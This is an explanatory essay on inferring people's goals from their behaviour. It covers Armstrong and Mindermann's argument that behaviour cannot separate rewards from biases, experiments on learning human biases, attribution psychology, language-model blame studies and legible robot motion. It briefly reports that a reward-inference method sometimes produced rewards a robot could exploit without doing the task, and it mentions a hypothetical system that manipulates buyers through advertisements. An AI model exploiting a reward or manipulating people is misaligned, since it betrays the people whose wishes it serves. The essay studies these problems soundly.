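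To find out whether Hong and colleagues' bound applies, a practitioner needs some tasks with known rewards, like those Reddy and colleagues used to learn users' beliefs. The practitioner can then compare the model's predictions for the true reward function with what people do. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups' work as evidence that reward inference is brittle, and proposes using such tasks to learn directly how behaviour relates to rewards. Collecting more behaviour with unknown goals can't replace these tasks because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018, behaviour alone doesn't determine both the reward function and the behavioural model.

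## Whether behaviour alone can reveal both goals and mistakes

An observer who doesn't know which mistakes an actor makes could try to learn them from the actor's behaviour, along with the actor's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work without an assumption that the behaviour itself doesn't supply. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Their argument has four steps:

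1. An actor's behaviour comes from a planner applied to a reward function. The planner is whatever turns the actor's wants into actions, including all the actor's biases.
2. Many planner–reward pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, and every possible reward function belongs to at least one of them.
3. Preferring simple pairs doesn't lead the observer to the right one.
4. The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner or the reward function that it can't learn by watching.

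They assume the observer knows the environment and what the actor would do in every situation, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching.

### One man and two lunches

Suppose the noodle shop and the café are both open every day, and the man always eats at the café. Several pairs fit:

| How he chooses | Reward for café | Reward for noodles | What an assistant would book |
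|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better option | 1 | 0 | The café |
| Always takes the worse option | −1 | 0 | The noodle shop |
| Goes to the café whatever he wants | 0 | 1 | The noodle shop |
| Goes to the café whatever he wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

Every pair gives the café a probability of 1 every day, so by Bayes' rule the odds between the pairs stay the same however many lunches the observer sees. The belief–desire trade-off has the same structure, with beliefs in place of the planner. A planner that leads to the café whatever the man wants fits any reward function, which is enough to prove the second step.

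The assistant can do little to limit the possible loss. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, always booking the same place, whether the café or the noodle shop, could give the man 2 less reward than booking the other. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

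### Why simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program that reproduces everything a person would do is presumably long. By adding a few lines to it, they construct three pairs that nobody would accept as a description of that person:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
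|---|---|---|
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does the worst thing |

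If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. The proof works for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign.

This doesn't yet show that the right pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what is rational, ranks below these three. For that, it must be clearly more complex than they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They give three reasons. The right pair must contain a lot of detail about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and may change their minds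 when they hear an argument. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

The amount of detail and the long search are weak evidence. A complicated pair can be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, and a simple law of physics can take centuries to find. If people's behaviour comes from something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both. Each of the three strange pairs would then consist of the right pair plus a few extra lines. Under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so the right pair would be about a million times as probable as a strange pair that is 20 bits longer.

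The disagreement about rationality is better evidence. A program can reproduce everything a person does without classifying any of it as a mistake, so the classification may well be additional information. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected that the draft hadn't justified its assumption about complexity, but later found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

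Another of their results depends less on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any pair, including the right one, gives a pair that fits the same behaviour and is about equally complex. For example, "he tries to maximize comfort" can be rewritten as "he tries to minimize discomfort". Which description is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum.

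The choice between the twins matters to an assistant because it tries to increase the reward, and one twin leads it to book the café while the other leads it to book the noodle shop. If the assistant only made predictions, the twins could be treated as a single theory in two notations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where no data can separate two theories that make identical predictions, and the choice between them makes no difference to anyone who only wants predictions.

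Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the pair in which the person wants nothing. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each strange pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three strange pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in others.

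### Whether people have a planner and a reward function

People's behaviour may not come from a reward function at all. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people instead act by completing patterns they have learned from their society, and that rational choice is one of the norms they can learn. The paper adds that IRL usually assumes a fixed reward function, which rules out the obvious explanation that someone changed their mind.

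If this is correct, no planner–reward pair is literally true of anyone. That doesn't help the observer, because many pairs still describe the man and there is no true one to look for. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, which is compatible with this position, treats ascribing preferences to people as a stance we take in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. An assistant that takes this stance still needs a reason to choose one description over another.

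Armstrong and Mindermann call such a reason a normative assumption, because it includes a view about which behaviour is roughly rational or which reward functions are likely. They compare their result with David Hume's claim that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

### Replies that bring in more evidence

**Known cognitive limits.** People forget things and can't plan far ahead, so an observer could exclude planners without these limits. But psychologists learned about the limits by giving people tasks and assuming that they were trying to succeed. Someone who wanted to forget a list of words, and was bad at forgetting, could produce the same results in a memory test. Excluding planners this way therefore requires an assumption about what the participants wanted, so behaviour alone is still not enough. Resource rationality, a related idea, treats biases as the best use of limited computing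 power in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in theory supply a prior over planners, but that it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

**Behaviour in many tasks.** If the man chooses the cheapest lunch on ten different streets, the observer can rule out that he simply likes one café. The observer still can't tell whether he likes low prices and chooses well, or likes high prices and always chooses badly. More streets reduce other kinds of ambiguity. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that an inferred reward function will carry over to new environments if the observed ones have sufficiently different transition probabilities. Such proofs assume the planner is known, so observing more tasks also requires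 a further premise about the planner.

The man could say that he prefers noodles, but speaking is also behaviour. A man who always acts against his own interests would say the opposite of what he wants. To use the statement, the observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows his own tastes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. Its robot asks a person to demonstrate a task again while paying attention to particular features. Because it asked about those features, it then assigns them a high rationality parameter and the rest a low one.

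**Looking inside the actor.** Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and her decision fits both. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The code is evidence beyond behaviour, so using it doesn't conflict with the theorem. But the observer would have to know what the parts of the program mean, and finding the equivalent parts in a human brain would be even harder.

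Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Hardly anyone would conclude that the student wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, but infer from this that people share normative assumptions. An observer who adopted these assumptions would be adding the premise that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary.

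None of these replies refutes the argument. The only one that could is the objection that, contrary to the conjecture, the right pair may be the simplest after all. Anyone making that objection would still have to explain how simplicity rules out the reversed twin.

### Learning biases across tasks

Shah and colleagues accept the argument and ask how well an observer can learn with a few added assumptions. Both their methods assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. One also assumes that the observer knows the reward function for some of the tasks. The other works without known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

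They tested both on simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, a myopic planner, one that was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one that was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The observer modelled the planner with a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration.

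Each method used 8,000 policies from a demonstrator. With known rewards, the observer trained its network on 7,000 of them, then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the other 1,000. Without known rewards, it trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. The score was the reward obtained by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The comparison used the same network with a fixed assumption about the demonstrator.

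| What the observer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the better fixed assumption. The last row illustrates the argument, since the inferred rewards were nearly useless without a premise about how well demonstrators choose. Yet this version was better than the others at predicting actions when the researchers moved the walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, against 63.6 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. This illustrates Steinhardt and Evans's warning that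 good predictions are weak evidence of the right goal.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because using a neural network as the planner reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent, while the learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5 per cent. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, an observer would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

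That comparison favours the exact algorithm, which assumes near-optimal choices, because this demonstrator did choose near-optimally. Across all twelve demonstrators the algorithm averaged only 71.9 per cent, because it did very badly with several of the noisy ones. Even in 2019, an observer who didn't know how noisy the demonstrator was would have done better with a learned planner.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that he couldn't formally define what it means to plan "in the same way" across environments, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for each one. In practice, the method relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. This tendency helps separate goals from mistakes, but only when combined with known rewards or the assumption that the actor is near-optimal.

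Shah also called the method with known rewards unrealistic in practice. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much to someone as one. This holds only if people weigh probabilities correctly, which an observer of biased people can't assume.

### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

*Supervised Reward Inference* skips the planner and goes directly from behaviour to rewards, which has largely removed the practical obstacle that Shah and colleagues met. On the same kind of grids, it came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, it also learned from gestures in which the demonstrating arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per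 cent for one trained on the true rewards.

The argument still applies to this method, as the paper acknowledges. The method needs examples of behaviour labelled with the true rewards, and new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the examples. The researchers wrote the reward functions for these experiments, so they could produce as many labels as they needed, and they usually used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. To label real people's behaviour, somebody has to decide what each person wanted. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

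A simpler use of labelled data is to estimate only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found, in simulations and a study with real people, that estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved reward learning, even when people had systematic biases. This needs far less data than learning a whole planner, but it still requires knowing what people wanted in some cases.

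Other recent methods restrict the planner in advance. Banerjee and colleagues estimate a driver's attentional biases within a specified cognitive model, and have applied the method to simulated drivers in recorded traffic scenes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the actor's regret shrinks, which rules out an actor who always picks the worse option. Under this assumption, when the actor chooses repeatedly between fixed options, the observer can treat the actor's latest action as the best one. The observer's total loss will then be at most 1 more than the limit on the actor's total loss.

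The assumption is weak, but it is false for someone who never learns. A learned planner will usually be slightly wrong, so Skalse and Abate's results on small modelling errors still apply.

The choice of premise matters most when the observer can influence the actor. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then observes that they buy the product. The buyers may be rational people who like the product, or the advertisements may have overridden their judgement. An observer who assumes that people always choose nearly optimally has to conclude that the buyers like the product.

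## How people misread one another's behaviour

An observer who attributes those purchases to the buyers' tastes, when the advertisements caused them, makes a mistake that psychologists have studied in people since the 1960s. Their experiments mostly concern dispositions (a person's lasting attitudes, abilities and traits) rather than the goal of a single act, but people need similar assumptions to infer either. As Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* explains, Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed that an observer must first conclude that the actor could perform the act, knew its likely consequences and wasn't forced into it. The observer then compares the act with the alternatives the actor rejected.

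### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) define correspondence bias as the tendency to infer another person's distinctive and lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Many textbooks call it the fundamental attribution error. It is an error by definition, because behaviour that the situation fully explains is no evidence of a disposition.

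The actor–observer asymmetry, proposed by Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett in the early 1970s, is the claim that actors attribute their actions to the demands of the situation, while observers attribute the same actions to the actor's stable dispositions. The explanations can differ in this way whichever one is correct. If a man who is late for work blames the trains and his colleague blames his poor planning, the explanations are asymmetric even if the colleague is right. If the trains were at fault and both of them blame his planning, both make the dispositional error, but there is no asymmetry.

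### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by another student in answer to an exam question. The essay either defended or criticized Castro. The students also saw the exam question, which either told the writer which side to take or left the choice open. They then guessed how much the writer would agree with ten statements, giving a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

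| What the exam question asked for | Mean score, pro-Castro essay | Mean score, anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The side the writer took | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Half of the difference between the two writers' scores remained (p < 0.001). The scores would have been about the same if the students had treated an essay written to order as no evidence.

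The ten students who read the pro-Castro essay written to order disagreed with one another much more than students in the other groups did, with a standard deviation of about 12 points compared with 3 to 4. Jones and Harris think that some of them gave more weight to the essay while others almost ignored it because of the exam question. They conclude that people take such constraints into account, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

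They also considered whether some students had missed the exam question or didn't believe the cover story. In a second experiment, they presented the essay as a draft for a college debate and had some participants write an assigned essay themselves before judging someone else's. The tendency appeared in all three experiments. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* notes that researchers have replicated it for more than 30 years, including with attitudes to other subjects.

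### Questioners and contestants

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) found a similar error in judgements of ability. They randomly assigned people to be questioners or contestants in a quiz. The questioners made up difficult questions from their own knowledge, and the contestants tried to answer them. People judged the questioners to be more knowledgeable than the contestants, even though the questioners chose the topics and so never had to show what they didn't know.

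Lumen Learning describes a version in which a contestant, Stan, could answer only one of five questions. Students rated Joe, the quizmaster, as significantly more intelligent than Stan, even though Joe could pick any five facts he knew while Stan had to answer whatever Joe asked. This difference in their options was plainly visible, unlike the pack of peanuts that a shopper doesn't notice.

### Four causes of correspondence bias

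Gilbert and Malone argue that psychologists had failed to agree on an explanation because correspondence bias is several phenomena with different causes. They describe four, of which two match an observer's assumptions about the actor:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Matching assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | The observer doesn't know what situation the actor is in, or how it looks to the actor | Options or beliefs |
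| Unrealistic expectations | The observer knows the situation but misjudges how people usually behave in it | Way of choosing |
| Inflated categorization | The observer expects a certain behaviour and so sees the act as more extreme than it was | None |
| Incomplete correction | The observer first infers a disposition, then adjusts too little for the situation | None |

A reader who never saw the exam question would lack awareness. One who saw it but thought few opponents of Castro would agree to defend him would have unrealistic expectations. Inflated categorization distorts how the observer perceives the behaviour. For example, someone who expects a speaker to be nervous in front of a hostile audience may mistake an ordinary pause for fear, and conclude that the speaker is an anxious person. With incomplete correction, the observer may have all the right assumptions and still not fully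 adjust their first judgment.

There is some evidence that people don't fully correct their judgements of others for the situation. *Correspondence Bias: Measurement, Consequences, and Correction* reports that making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias in the people most prone to it. In three experiments reported in *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias*, participants had full information about the situation and its effect on behaviour. The bias persisted even when a simple subtraction would have avoided it, so lack of awareness of the situation and unrealistic expectations about its effect can't be the whole explanation. The bias also extended to inanimate objects, which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on how people think about minds.

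### When the inference is reasonable

An essay can be evidence of the writer's attitude even if someone else assigned the side it argues. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, shows that such an essay gives no evidence of attitude only if whoever assigned the side ignored the writer's attitude and the pressure to comply was equally effective whatever that attitude was. For example, if some opponents of Castro would have refused to write an assigned defence of him, or written a half-hearted one, a spirited defence makes it more likely that the writer supports him.

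Jennings puts this into a Bayesian model, with a prior over the writer's possible attitudes. The model assumes that writers compromise between their own views and the request:

expected position of essay = (1 − s) × writer's attitude + s × assigned position

Here s is the strength of the pressure, from 0 (a free choice) to 1 (pressure nobody can resist). Actual essays vary around the expected position.

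Suppose students' attitudes to Castro average −2 with a standard deviation of 2, where negative numbers mean opposition. The exam question asks for an essay at +2, the writer produces exactly that, and essays vary around their expected position with a standard deviation of 1. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the observer's best estimate of the writer's attitude depends on s as follows:

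| Assumed strength of the pressure | Estimated attitude |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −2 |

If the pressure was irresistible, an observer who assumes a strength of 0.5 will judge the writer to be 2 points more favourable to Castro than the evidence warrants. The error comes from the observer's model of how the writer behaves, since the calculation is correct.

The model also explains how readers judge half-hearted essays. In one of Jennings's examples, a writer told to argue at +2 manages only +1. The writer's estimated attitude is +0.56 if the pressure was weak (0.25) but −0.72 if it was strong (0.75), because only an opponent would resist so much pressure. Jones and Harris likewise found that when writers told to argue one side presented both, readers concluded that the writers opposed the side they had been assigned.

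Jennings can reproduce the main results of the first Castro experiment by assuming that few students supported Castro and that the exam question exerted a pressure of 0.6. The model also fits new ratings from 127 students who judged essays written to order. Their average ratings of the writers were −0.56 and 1.16 on a scale from −4 to 4, and the model gives −0.50 and 1.21 with a pressure of 0.75. But Jennings tried several values for the pressure and kept one that fitted. The fit shows that a consistent set of beliefs could lead to these ratings, but not that the students held those beliefs.

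Consistent judgements can also be wrong. Jennings cites research in which participants judged essays that other participants had actually written to order. Their estimates of the writers' attitudes were closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. Uncertainty about the strength of the pressure may explain these judgements, but it doesn't make them accurate. It also can't easily explain the bias that remained when people knew exactly what effect the situation had.

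### The missing actor–observer asymmetry

Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles found almost no actor–observer asymmetry on average, although textbooks have long treated it as firmly established. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method and the measure. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings reduced it to zero.

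The effect did appear in some conditions:

- For negative events, actors blamed the situation more than observers did. For positive events the pattern reversed, so the two effects cancelled out.
- The predicted asymmetry appeared when the event was hypothetical, or when the study portrayed the actor as highly unusual.
- In 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words, the average effect was 0.32. In the ten of these that looked only at people who knew each other well, it was 0.42.

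The last result goes against what Jones and Nisbett expected, which was a weaker effect between people who know each other well. The first result could arise because people want to look good, and so take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

The meta-analysis doesn't test correspondence bias. According to *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis After Full Inspection*, which accompanies it, Malle left out 95 articles that had seemed plausible candidates. Nine of them were about inferring traits or attitudes, as Jones and Harris's experiments were. So one can accept the average of zero and still think that people infer too much about writers' attitudes from essays they were told to write.

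### Reasons and their background

Malle and colleagues think that dividing explanations into "person" and "situation" is a mistake. Both "I yelled at him because he broke the window" and "I yelled at him because it was so hot outside" mention the situation, but only the first gives the speaker's reason for yelling. The heat may have affected the speaker without being part of their reasoning.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of explanation for intentional acts. A reason is a belief or desire on which the actor based the decision to act, as when Kim doesn't vote because she thinks none of the candidates is trustworthy. A causal history describes what led to such reasons, as in "Kim is lazy" or "her whole family is apolitical", though Kim presumably didn't decide not to vote on the grounds that she is lazy.

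Malle and colleagues tested both ways of classifying explanations in nine studies with over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations:

| Difference between actors and observers | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Actors give more reasons and fewer causal histories | 0.69 |
| Among reasons, actors cite more beliefs and fewer desires | 0.40 |
| Actors more often state a belief as a plain fact | 0.45 |
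| Observers cite the person more and the situation less | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| Observers cite more stable traits | 0.09 (not significant) |

In the first study, 139 students recalled behaviour they had tried to explain. For intentional acts explained by reasons, actors gave an average of 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires, while observers gave 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires. Malle and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer because they often depend on details that only the actor knows. This fits the belief–desire trade-off in the case of Harold's walk to the library. But when observers mention a belief, they are more likely than actors to mark it as one. An actor says she turned on the sprinkler "because the plants were dry", while an observer says "because she thought the plants were dry", which allows that she may have been wrong.

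Observers didn't give more reasons for an actor's behaviour when they knew the actor well, but they did when they were motivated to make the actor look good. In one study, 29 students told a story from their lives and explained some of the things they had done in it. Other students, who didn't know them, listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. Actors gave more reasons than observers, by 1.03 standard deviations. When the researchers asked observers to present the storyteller in a positive light, they gave nearly as many reasons as actors normally did, and the gap fell to 0.20. The study didn't test whether these reasons were correct, so it shows only that observers can come up with more reasons if they try.

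### Language models in both roles

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models explain a failure differently depending on their role. They used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of failures with no clear culprit. In half, an AI agent misunderstands a person's request, and in the other half one agent plans a task and another carries it out. For example, one agent asks another to "clean up" some code, and the second deletes functions that nothing seems to use. The request was vague, but the second agent could have asked for clarification.

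Each model judged every record twice. One prompt told it that it had performed the actions itself, and the other that it was reviewing another agent's work. It had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external one, such as a vague request. The human-like pattern is to choose an external cause as the actor and an internal one as the reviewer. The table gives the number of records out of 100 that produced this pattern, with the number that produced its reverse in brackets:

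| Model | Person and agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 (1) | 23 (3) |
| GPT-5 | 22 (1) | 23 (10) |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 (1) | 23 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 (2) | 31 (8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 (4) | 29 (3) |
| QwQ-32B | 18 (3) | 25 (4) |

All six models produced the human-like pattern in more than 20 per cent of the records with two agents, but only two did so when a person made the request. A model that answered somewhat at random would also change its answer between prompts, but about equally often in each direction. The difference between the rates of the human-like pattern and its reverse is therefore better evidence of an effect than the first rate alone. When a person made the request, GPT-5.1 produced the human-like pattern 5 times out of 100 and the reverse once, a difference that could easily be chance. It blamed the agent in both roles the other 94 times.

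The prompts changed the model's role as well as its point of view. A reviewer's job is to find faults, so a model in that role may blame the agent for that reason alone. A neutral bystander would have made a better comparison. The test also covers only failures. Malle found that people show the predicted asymmetry for failures and the reverse for successes, but this test can't show whether the models also reverse the pattern.

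In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B chose how much risk to take while foraging near a predator, then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit than blame on average, while people in the same task claimed 0.081 more.

Li and colleagues measured how models assign blame, not how they infer goals. A model could blame either the agent for deleting the functions or the vague request, whether or not it understood what the first agent wanted. They also trained a version of Qwen3-4B to argue against its first reaction before deciding on the cause. On financial questions where the researchers knew whether the agent had received the necessary evidence, the human-like pattern fell from 22.7 to 5.4 per cent of cases, and accuracy in identifying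 the cause rose from 50.0 to 71.2 per cent. After training, the model's answer depended much less on its role, but it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the inference of dispositions by asking three language models whether effort, ability, task difficulty or luck explained a person's success or failure. The two larger models favoured effort and ability, while the smallest favoured difficulty and luck. The answers also varied with the person's gender, nationality, race and religion. But the short descriptions given to the models didn't establish the real cause, so a preference for effort and ability isn't necessarily correspondence bias. The paper's "Actor-Observer" setting adds a second person who offers an explanation, and doesn't put the model itself in either role.

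### How far the comparison with machines goes

Correspondence bias is a precedent for errors about the choice set. The students treated an essay written on an assigned side as partly a free choice, just as the robot that Jonnavittula and Losey describe treats spilled coffee as something the person could have avoided. But the students did make some allowance for the assignment, halving the difference they saw between the two writers when the exam question set the side. The robot's error is more extreme, because a program that assumes a free choice would make no allowance.

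People and these programs make this mistake for different reasons. The robot's model omits the fact that the joystick prevents a better movement, whereas Jones and Harris's students had the exam question in front of them. If a designer corrects the choice set in a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, this particular error disappears, but people may still make it when they have the correct information. A language model may be more like people here, since it doesn't necessarily apply Bayes' rule to its input. Li and colleagues' results don't show whether it is, because their records have no correct answer and the models had to assign blame. Language models also tend to overestimate how rational people are, but that is a mistake about how people choose, not about what constrains them.

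The conclusions differ too. A student who decides that the writer supports Castro has inferred a lasting attitude, while a reward function may describe only what someone wants in one task. The difference matters less once an assistant uses the reward function in new situations, because it is treating the inferred preference as a lasting feature of the person. As long as the situation stays the same, either observer can keep predicting well and so miss the mistake.

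The actor–observer asymmetry is a much weaker precedent, because inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs explain only the behaviour of others, not their own, and because the general effect in people is close to zero. The more relevant finding is that, when explaining an action, observers mention fewer of the actor's beliefs than actors do. Standard IRL leaves out even more, because it assumes that the actor shares the observer's model of how actions work.

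## Legibility: acting so that an observer infers the right goal

In intended recognition, an actor who knows that someone is watching can make errors like these less likely by choosing behaviour that reveals the goal. To do this, the actor has to model the observer, and that model can be wrong too.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving the way people expect can conflict with making a robot's goal clear.

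### Predictable and legible motion

Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect given the goal, while legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to handwriting in a diary, which people produce by habit and with little effort, and legible motion to handwriting in a note that someone else has to read, which takes more care.

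Both properties depend on a cost function C, which represents what the observer thinks an efficient actor would minimize, such as the length of the path. The predictability score of a motion is exp(−C), so cheaper motions score higher. For legibility, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the motion so far. If a hand started at S and has reached Q, the probability of goal G is

P(G | motion from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

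V_G(x) is the lowest possible cost of getting from x to G. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed motion with the cost of the best route from the start. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole motion:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments. For a motion that lasts T seconds, it could be T − t.

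### A reach towards one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. The robot wants the cup on the right. The observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the goal and expects short paths, with a penalty of 1 for every 4 cm of path.

The robot could reach straight for the cup. It could also swing out to the right until the hand is directly in front of the cup and 10 cm nearer to it, then move straight ahead. The formula gives these probabilities for the right-hand cup:

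| Distance moved forward | Straight reach | Swing to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 82% |
| 20 cm | 75% | 89% |
| 30 cm | 92% | 96% |

If these three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the legibility score is 0.70 for the straight reach and 0.87 for the swing. But the swing is 2.9 cm longer, which halves its predictability score.

A program that maximizes the legibility score produces exaggerated motion, even though the score has no term for exaggeration. The closer together the cups are, the more exaggerated the motion is. With three cups in a row, the most legible reach for the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest the cup on that side.

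### What people inferred from the motion

To test the theory, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of an actor reaching towards one of two objects. The actor was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out. Each reach had two versions, one that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their drawing. The predictable reach scored 0.8 higher on average than the legible one (p < 0.001). Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They earned more points for answering correctly sooner and none for a wrong answer. The legible reach averaged 6.75 points and the predictable one 5.73 (p = 0.019), while guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5.

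Both effects were small, each explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The prediction about expected motion also failed for HERB, whose legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the straight one.

### When the actor is wrong about the observer

The researchers asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they expected HERB to reach for the object. Each imagined a different path or gave a different reason for it. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought HERB would push against the other object for support. The researchers had assumed that observers would expect a straight reach, but these observers had different beliefs about what HERB could do.

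This is a second-order mismatch, a difference between the observer's model and what the actor assumes that model is. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a robot has to make its plans legible within the observer's model of the robot, which may be inaccurate. A robot that knows about an inaccuracy can plan around it, as HERB could if it knew that people think it can't reach straight ahead. Persiani and Hellström leave aside cases where the two models differ too much for this to work, and suggest that the robot may then have to explain itself.

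**Goals the observer considers.** Suppose the observer of the two cups also thinks the robot might want a third cup, 20 cm to the right of the one it is reaching for. The robot doesn't take this cup into account and swings to the right as before to make its goal clear. When the hand has moved 10 cm forward, the observer wrongly favours the third cup, giving it a probability of 62 per cent and the true goal 31 per cent. If the robot had reached straight, the observer would have favoured the true goal, with a probability of 41 per cent.

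A robot can also signal a goal that the observer doesn't care about. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway mainly needs to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth past a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. Each person met five versions of the robot. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart:

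| What the robot signals | Time before closest approach | Rated competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| The end of the hallway it is heading for | 0.08 s | 4.62 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen to suit the walker | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| The passing side that is already emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 |

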